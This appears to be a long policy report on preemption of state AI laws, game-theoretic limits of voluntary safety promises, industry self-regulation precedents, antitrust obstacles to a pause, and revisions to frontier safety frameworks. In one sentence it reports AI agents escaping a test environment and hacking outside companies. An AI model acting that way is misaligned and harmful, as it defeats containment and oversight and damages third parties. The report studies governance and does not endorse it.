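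The legal researcher Charlie Bullock expected courts to read the ban more broadly. Bullock (2026) explains in *Congress Should Do Something* that courts interpreting similar phrases have considered what a state law does as well as what it names. Federal law stops states from regulating slaughterhouses, so California tried banning the sale of certain meat instead. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it worked as "a command to slaughterhouses". By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots might count as regulating development if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

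Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly displace Colorado's replacement law. It would also displace a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He was more worried that it would block laws states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when AI might be much more dangerous. He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but concluded that it would do more harm than good unless its preemption was narrowed.

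Trahan's office argued that the three-year limit would force Congress to return to the subject. But Congress can extend a measure that has powerful beneficiaries, as it did with the Bush tax cuts. In 1998 Congress also barred states for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access. It extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016.

The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not have affected states' general laws, protections for children or rules for businesses that use AI. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, welcomed the narrower preemption in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned against the June draft, objected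 that the new bill would still displace state safeguards (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*).

House committees approved eleven AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, describes three competing Senate proposals, including Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence, with no timetable for a vote on any of them.

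### The bills of late 2026

On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but let states keep more protective ones. Two stronger bills followed within two weeks. None of the three would override more protective state laws, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

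| Bill | Main sponsors | How it would control frontier models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan | Independent organisations evaluate models; there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model; independent organisations evaluate it |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican | Government evaluators work inside companies; models must meet federal standards; developers are liable for unintended actions that harm others |

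All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. It is the only one with a Republican sponsor, since Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, which would give opponents time to weaken them before any company had to comply. The current Congress ends in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

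Anthropic had circulated a proposal of its own, which Politico published on October 16. The Next Web reported that the proposal would have overridden some state laws and that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill then before Congress. Under Anthropic's text, the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Without the new wording, it is unclear whether the original was a drafting mistake or a negotiating position.

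### Uniformity or experiment?

Companies reasonably complain about having to comply with fifty sets of rules. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and even a company that obeys every state law has to pay staff or lawyers to read the bills. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte presented the original FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". Small companies may suffer most, since a large developer can spread its legal costs over far more customers.

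State laws also raise a democratic problem. If California required a company to change how it trains its models, the changed models would probably also reach people in Texas, who can't vote for California's legislature. But preempting state laws without a federal replacement would leave people in both states less protected, including those who had voted for more protection.

The argument that a patchwork of state laws burdens companies is weaker for frontier safety than for other AI rules. According to Bullock, the transparency provisions in California, New York and Illinois are substantially identical, and the June draft copied some of California's almost word for word. A developer that complies with one of these laws has therefore done much of the work for the others. One benefit of state experiments is that they gave Congress a working text to start from. State rules on hiring software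 and chatbots vary more, so a national standard would probably save companies more money there.

A federal regulator could still do things that states can't do well. Illinois requires outside audits, but the companies choose and pay their auditors, and the law gives no agency explicit power to set detailed audit standards. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being easy on their clients. A federal agency could license auditors and withdraw the licences of lenient ones. He also argues that if AI becomes a serious threat to national security, only the federal government will have the expertise and authority to respond, and that it can't build that expertise in a few months.

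This is a strong argument for a federal law, but a weaker one for preemption. Congress can license auditors and leave state laws in place, as the new bills would. Companies might then face some duplicate audits and reports, but Congress could reduce the duplication by letting a federal report satisfy any state that asks for the same information.

### What protected the state laws

The Senate's rules were a major reason state AI laws survived attempts in Congress to override them in 2025. The rules narrowed the moratorium, allowed a separate vote on it, and let Democrats block the version meant for the defence bill. But they would not have been enough if every Republican senator had wanted a ban. Republican state officials gave some of those senators a reason to oppose one. In June 2025, 17 Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop the moratorium. Tennessee's music industry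 also had a direct stake in one of the laws at risk.

Companies disagreed with each other as well. In June 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly opposed the moratorium, while other developers and investors lobbied for a single national standard. A year later, groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the Obernolte-Trahan draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The companies might unite if Congress offered a standard they all liked. Anthropic's leaked bill suggests that even an opponent of the moratorium could accept some preemption.

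Incidents have had mixed effects. The Mythos announcement helped produce the June draft, which would have displaced state laws. But in September, after a summer of accidents involving AI agents, a coalition letter published by ARI (2026) urged the Senate to set a strong federal floor and not to eliminate strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". Its signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to the Institute for Family Studies. That same week, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

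Public opinion probably helped defeat preemption, but its influence is harder to trace. A poll published by the newsletter *Transformer* found that voters wanted the next president to support slowing AI down. In November 2026, voters also passed more than 30 local and state measures to restrict data centres. But AI does not seem to have decided many people's votes for Congress (Hashim, 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). Preemption had also failed twice before the accidents of 2026, so it could be defeated without public alarm.

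### What the midterms change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that they took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans. From January, they will control which bills reach a vote. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) notes that this upends Republican plans to preempt state AI laws. Democrats also won several races for governor, and *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) predicts more activity in the states as a result.

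A new federal law is still a long way off. The morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. Even then, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. President Trump also keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) pointed out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto.

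Preemption is therefore most likely to return through a trade. The president wants a single national standard, and Democrats want binding safety rules. Each side can block the other, so a compromise might give Democrats some new duties for developers and change the federal standard from a minimum that states can exceed back into a maximum. Democrats will be most tempted to accept after a serious accident, when voters want Congress to pass something quickly. If the industry then weakened the federal rules once public attention had faded, as Coffee's cycle predicts, states could not fill the gap.

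A federal floor carries the same risk to a lesser degree, because someone has to decide which law is more protective. Suppose a federal law requires developers to report every serious incident within 15 days, while a state requires reports within 24 hours but only for incidents that injure someone. The state deadline is shorter, but the federal law covers more incidents, so a company could plausibly argue in court that the federal law overrides the state one. Congress could avoid most such disputes by requiring that laws be compared one duty at a time, or by letting states enforce any requirement that a company can meet without breaking the federal law.

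## Why voluntary safety promises weaken under competition

If Congress overrode state AI laws without replacing them, people would have to rely mostly on AI companies' promises. Legislatures can't repeal those promises, but a company can withdraw its own, and competition gives it a reason to. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged no company could realistically slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

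A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because the promiser would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. Good intentions don't make a promise credible. A chief executive may sincerely plan to hold back a dangerous model, then lose her job or find that a month's delay costs ten times what she expected. A landlord who holds three months' rent as a deposit relies less on the tenant's honesty, because the tenant could lose that money by breaking the lease.

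### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies each have a safeguard, such as testing every model for two months before releasing it. Each must decide whether to keep the safeguard without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to the companies, in arbitrary units.

| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps the safeguard | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
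| A drops it | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B keeps the safeguard, A gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping it. If B drops the safeguard, A gets 2 by dropping and 1 by keeping. Dropping the safeguard is therefore better for A whatever B does, which makes it A's dominant strategy, and the same is true for B. Both companies drop the safeguard and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and talking beforehand doesn't solve it, because each company still does better by breaking an agreement to keep the safeguard.

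A penalty can change the outcome. Dropping the safeguard always gains a company exactly 1, so the company will keep it if the expected penalty is larger than 1. The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the size of the penalty. If outsiders would notice only one breach in four, the penalty has to be larger than 4.

Companies also meet again, so each can punish the other later. Suppose each keeps its safeguard until the other drops one, and then drops its own forever. How well this threat works depends on the discount factor, δ, which is how much a unit gained in the next round is worth now. The two options are worth:

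- Keeping the safeguard: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- Dropping it now: 4 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping the promise is at least as good as dropping it when 3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + 2δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. The company that drops its promise first gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so the threat deters it only if it cares enough about later rounds.

Slow detection makes cooperation harder. If a company could hide its breach for two rounds, it would gain 1 in each round before the other retaliated, and the discount factor would have to be at least 0.71 to sustain cooperation. To retaliate, the second company drops its safeguard too, which harms the people the safeguards protected as well as costing the first company money.

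### When the race seems nearly over

A company's discount factor depends partly on whether it expects later rounds to matter, even if that expectation is wrong. Suppose a company values a payoff in the next round at 0.95 of the same payoff today, but thinks there is a 50% chance that the current round will decide the race. Its effective discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475, which is too low for the threat of retaliation to work. If it thought the chance was 10%, the factor would be 0.855 and cooperation could survive.

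In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had started to speed up its own development across the industry, and that this could outrun people's ability to control it. An executive who expects this acceleration to give the leader a permanent advantage has little reason to fear what a rival might do in five years. The companies most alarmed by fast progress may therefore find it hardest to trust one another.

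But alarm also changes the payoffs. If dropping a safeguard adds a 5% chance of an accident that would reduce the company's payoff by 30 units, the expected loss is 1.5 units, which is enough to make keeping the safeguard the better choice. Executives may still underestimate this risk for their own company. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that each developer might believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going.

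The game also leaves out reputation, staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says other companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. If a safeguard attracts staff and customers worth more than 1 unit, a company does worse by dropping it. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) offers some support for this. It reports that in September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same.

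Amodei has an obvious interest in this argument, because it implies that building a leading AI company makes the industry safer. He accepts that commercial pressure also lowers standards and that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field. His mechanism probably works best for practices that recruits can see and rivals can copy easily. Hosting evaluators is a much smaller burden than delaying a flagship model for six months, and few companies would accept that delay to attract some job candidates.

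### Chemicals and nuclear power

Other industries have tried to keep promises like these for decades. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a program that every member had to join. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no pollution targets. Members assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive.

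King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program worked. They used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what its size and branch of the industry would predict. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

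When the researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were relative to non-members. So the study is stronger evidence that the program failed to speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed them down. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but non-members improved faster after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen", which made careful and careless firms look alike and shifted public pressure onto non-members.

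The association had threatened to expel members that persistently ignored the codes but had never expelled one. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association later became stricter. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes and created a mandatory security program with outside verification, according to an industry representative quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

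Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, found that it made accidents at members' plants substantially less likely. A likely reason is that an explosion makes the news and hurts the whole industry's reputation, while few people notice a routine release of solvent. AI companies may likewise cooperate more readily to prevent a spectacular incident than gradual harm.

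The nuclear industry went much further. In December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experts from other utilities, inspect each plant about every two years and give it a grade. INPO's president shows the grades to the assembled chief executives, and the industry's insurer charges less for plants that do well. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered one of the plants to shut down.

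The average American nuclear reactor shut down unexpectedly about seven times in 1980 and less than once a year by 2000. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry body Joseph Rees studied in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), deserves only part of the credit, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. But utilities had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. Most had a local monopoly, so spending more on safety did not lose them customers to utilities that spent less. Federal law also makes the owners of every American reactor share the cost of a serious accident at any of them, and each could now owe more than $150 million per reactor.

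### Banks and clothing brands

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks and support from the United Nations. Members promised to cut the greenhouse-gas emissions linked to their lending and investment to net zero by 2050, and to set targets for 2030. Each bank chose its own targets and could leave at any time. By late 2024, the alliance had about 140 members.

Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The other five of the six largest American banks had left by January 7, 2025, and Canada's largest banks followed later that month. In April the remaining members loosened the requirement to align their lending with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer, and in October the remaining members voted to end the alliance.

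The Bangladesh Accord had much firmer terms. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and two international union federations began signing a five-year contract, and more than 200 brands eventually joined. It covered about 1,600 factories. The work went in four steps:

1. Independent engineers inspected a factory and published what they found.
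2. The owner had to repair the hazards by a deadline.
3. The brands had to make sure that the owner could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from an owner who refused to make them.
4. If the unions thought a brand had broken the contract, they could take it to binding arbitration, and national courts could enforce the result.

In 2016 the unions took two brands to arbitration in The Hague. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs. By 2018 factories had fixed roughly 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections.

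The signatories may have been more willing than average, since several large American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, refused to sign and set up their own, less binding program. The promise was also fairly cheap. A brand paid at most $500,000 a year towards the Accord's running costs, though some also helped pay for repairs. An AI company could lose far more than that in a day by delaying a leading model.

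### What made the difference

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Bangladesh Accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | Members assessed themselves | Regular inspections by experts | Members reported on their own targets | Independent inspections, with published results |
| Penalties | Expulsion, never used | Peer pressure, dearer insurance, referral to the regulator | Removal from the alliance | Binding arbitration |
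| Exposure to another member's accident | Damage to reputation | Shared costs, damage to reputation and tighter rules | Very little | Damage to reputation |
| Regulator in the background | Yes, but not tied to the program | Yes, with the power to close plants | None that enforced the promises; some US officials opposed them | Weak in Bangladesh; courts elsewhere could enforce awards |
| Ease of exit | Easy, but a firm had to leave the trade association | Very difficult | Easy | Difficult before the contract ended |

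The two programs with independent inspections and real penalties did better, but four cases are too few to show which of these features matters most. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) similarly finds that effective programs rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance. The Accord also shows that companies in a highly competitive industry can keep a promise without a strong local regulator if someone outside the industry can enforce the contract.

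AI companies resemble the nuclear industry in that there are only a few leading developers, and an accident at one can bring public anger and new rules for all of them. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked into outside companies, Amodei urged every frontier developer to act as if it had happened to them. But AI companies compete much harder than nuclear utilities did, share no liability, and can leave a voluntary agreement about as easily as the banks could.

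### Free-riding and hostile governments

Voluntary promises can fail through free-riding, when companies enjoy the benefits of an agreement and leave the effort to others. They can also fail because a government punishes companies for keeping them. Responsible Care's weaker members were free-riders, who used the program's good name while doing little, without any government pressure to pollute more.

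The American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance mainly because of political pressure. Nineteen Republican state attorneys general had been investigating the six largest banks since 2022, and Texas was reviewing whether members could keep underwriting its public bonds. All six left within about a month, after an election that strengthened their critics. Competition alone wouldn't explain that timing. But once they had left, the remaining banks were making a promise that their largest rivals were not. When Barclays left, it said the alliance no longer had enough global banks to support its work.

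Many of the alliance's members may have barely been keeping their promise even before the politics changed. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) used European loan records and found that banks with net-zero commitments had not cut lending to the polluting sectors they had targeted any more than other banks had.

The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Suppose a government imposes a cost *g* on any company that keeps its safeguard. In the repeated game, a company that drops the safeguard now gains 1 + *g* in the first round and loses 1 − *g* in each later one, so cooperation requires a discount factor of at least (1 + *g*)/2. A *g* of 0.5 raises that minimum from 0.5 to 0.75. If *g* is above 1, both companies would rather drop the safeguard together than keep it together, so more trust or monitoring between them will not help.

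Better inspections and larger penalties reduce free-riding, but they can make political pressure worse. A hostile official can use a public list of members to choose whom to investigate, and can more easily portray strict common rules as a conspiracy. An agreement can better survive such pressure if people outside the industry have rights under it. Factory owners and the government in Bangladesh wanted the Accord's inspectors out, and in 2020 a local council that includes factory owners took over the inspections. The brands lost control of the inspections, but the unions kept their contract with the brands and signed a new one with them in 2021.

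### Promises that depend on rivals

A unilateral commitment is a promise that a company says it will keep whatever its competitors do. In the two-company game, a company that keeps such a promise alone gets 1, the worst result in the table. A conditional commitment binds a company only if its rivals do the same, and Anthropic moved towards commitments of this kind in 2026. If both companies make one and can check on each other quickly, neither can get 4 by breaking it or end up with 1 by keeping it. The remaining outcomes are 3 each if both keep it and 2 each if neither does, so both are better off keeping it.

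A company that would abandon its safety promise once a rival overtook it is more honest if it makes the promise conditional. A legislator who believes an unconditional promise to stop may decide that a law is unnecessary. She can infer from a conditional promise that the company expects to continue unless someone restrains its competitors. A conditional promise is also easier to keep, because the company can continue without breaking its word when competition is fiercest.

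The public gets less from a conditional promise, however. If four companies would keep a safeguard only when a fifth, more reckless company does, that company decides whether all five keep it. A conditional promise can also make a company look responsible without requiring it to do anything until the condition is met. A company could choose a condition that it knew its rivals would never satisfy.

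Even when a company makes a conditional promise sincerely, the conditions may never be met. Felstead reports that in June 2026 Anthropic's research institute said it expected the company to slow down or pause if its closest rivals verifiably did the same. He adds that the institute thought a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. If five developers each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about a third of the time.

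In an older conditional promise, OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project is "value-aligned, safety-conscious" and close to building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that the charter doesn't define which projects qualify or how anyone would measure their chances, so OpenAI could deny indefinitely that the condition had been met.

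A better condition would name the companies it depends on, let the promise take effect once most of them had joined, and have an outside body decide whether they had complied. Companies that joined would still have to accept some risk from those that refused. They would also have to satisfy competition law, because a precise set of matching promises closely resembles an agreement among competitors.

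### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harm to it. But they treat a few types as illegal *per se*, meaning companies can't justify them. Agreements to limit output are usually in this group, and a joint pause is an agreement not to develop or sell new products for a time.

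Safety may not be a valid defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, which fall mostly on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

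He assesses four ways of organising a pause, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023:

| Type of pause | How it works | Legal risk in the US |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary | Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Companies sign a contract to stop when a model fails a test | High |
| Shared auditor | Each company signs separately with an auditor, who tells all of them to pause when any model fails | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
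| Legal requirement | The law orders companies to stop | None under the Sherman Act |

Competition law therefore discourages the features that make a commitment credible. Clear terms, notice to competitors, verification and penalties for breach would help a pause last, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. King and Lenox note that competition law often restricts the penalties companies can impose on one another, which is one reason the trade association behind Responsible Care had so little control over its members.

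On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) under the Sherman Act, alleging that they agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and doesn't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day an OpenAI executive confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

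A company may lawfully copy a rival's safety practice if it decides to on its own, so public statements alone seem a weak basis for the case. The weeks of private talks could matter more, depending on whether the companies discussed how to test models or how quickly to release them. But the suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails. Amodei hopes that when one company publicly announces a safeguard, others will follow, which is close to what the plaintiffs describe as an offer and an acceptance.

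AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration calls the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Their suspicion is reasonable, because the numbers in the two-company game would also describe a cartel if "keep the safeguard" became "keep prices high". Unlike a cartel, which overcharges the public, a real safeguard protects it, but a court might struggle to tell whether a six-month delay was mainly for safety or for profit.

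A narrower exemption would be easier to justify. Felstead suggests amending a 1993 law that protects joint research so that it also covers pauses with a specific safety trigger, a time limit and outside review. The law now probably covers agreements to design safety tests together, but not agreements to stop selling a product. He thinks most other cooperation, such as sharing incident reports or testing each other's models, is unlikely to be illegal anyway.

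Official guidance might be enough for that kind of cooperation. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for public input on new ones in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the unnamed antitrust experts asked about a coordinated AI slowdown opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

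Guidance would do much less for an agreement to pause. It doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and a later administration could withdraw it. A law that required every frontier developer to stop at the same danger level would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. They also wouldn't have to trust one another to stop, as long as someone enforced the law against all of them.

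## How AI companies have kept, changed and dropped their commitments

No law binds every AI developer, so companies decide for themselves whether to keep their safety promises. Seven companies made the first large set of promises to the Biden White House in July 2023, including to test models before release and protect them from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. Researchers have now had time to check whether the companies kept these promises.

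### Keeping score

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on 30 indicators based on their promises, counting only conduct they had made public. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had had the least time to act on its commitments. The average was 52.5%. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. Leading developers may take these promises more seriously, or they may publish more because they face more questions.

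Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The average score was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. Some of those eleven may have good security that they don't describe publicly because the details could help thieves, but outsiders relying on the promise can't tell whether they do.

A second project scored the promises in twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.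 All twelve frameworks scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks between versions without a clear justification. In its February 2025 draft, xAI described steps it "would" take, but in the August version it changed several of these to steps it "may" take. xAI cannot break the reworded commitments, because "may" leaves it free not to take those steps.

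In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for slower AI development, graded eight companies on their safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

Such scores go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues ranked Anthropic first for a framework that included a promise to pause, which Anthropic dropped in February 2026.

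### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy worked like this:

1. Anthropic tested its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. Each level of ability called for a matching set of safeguards, known as an AI Safety Level. Level 3, for example, includes filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and stronger protection against theft.
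3. If a model was about to reach a new level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training or release until they were.

The promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how it changed between versions of the policy. (Both work at GovAI, a research organisation, but wrote in their own names.) In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The first exception would probably never have applied, whereas the second could have applied as soon as one careless competitor caught up.

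Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

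The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists every revision since. The table below also includes the wider exception that Williams and Freund describe.

| Version | What became looser | What Anthropic added or tightened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Wider exception for competitors; longer gap between tests; fewer fixed test methods | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; new reports on abilities and safeguards |
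| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A threshold for helping state weapons programs |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Nothing |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No more promise to pause; the strongest security becomes a recommendation | Regular reports on overall risk; a public list of safety goals |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The AI research threshold gets the harder-to-reach of two possible readings | A statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
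| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | Anthropic's oversight trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Unclear: Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Nothing major |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower AI research threshold; fewer employees see unredacted reports | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a public report |

Most of the commitments Anthropic loosened had limited what it could do, while many of those it added require it to disclose information.

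In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic narrowed the Level 3 security standard on May 14, 2025, then put that standard into effect for the first time eight days later. It explained that few employees could steal a model and that the threats Level 3 addresses don't mainly involve theft by insiders. That may be correct, but the timing stands out because a company has the strongest reason to narrow a standard just before it has to meet it.

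### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on February 24, 2026, divides safeguards into those the company will maintain whatever its competitors do and those it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone. The first group includes the Level 3 protections already in place. The second includes security that could stop hackers working for a government, which the think tank RAND calls Security Level 4.

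Williams and Freund point out that this change reverses Anthropic's default. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors had weaker ones. Now it promises weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if its competitors do or it has a clear lead. The two versions might lead to the same safeguards in a given case, but Anthropic no longer has to justify doing less, and somebody else has to show that it should do more.

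In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover some models that it uses only internally, and in them Anthropic must explain why the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls "ambitious but achievable" and doesn't treat as binding.

Anthropic still promises in an appendix to delay, but only under either of two conditions. The first is that it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. This condition will seldom hold, since Amodei wrote in November that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has its risks under control. A third clause calls for a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard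 if the cost is similar, but it doesn't require any delay in the meantime.

### Anthropic's reasons

In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with pushing the company to build filters against weapons-related requests, and said OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But it also said three things had gone wrong.

The thresholds turned out to be hard to measure. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that are quick to run, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. A laboratory trial with human participants would be better evidence, but by the time one ends, a more powerful model is available.

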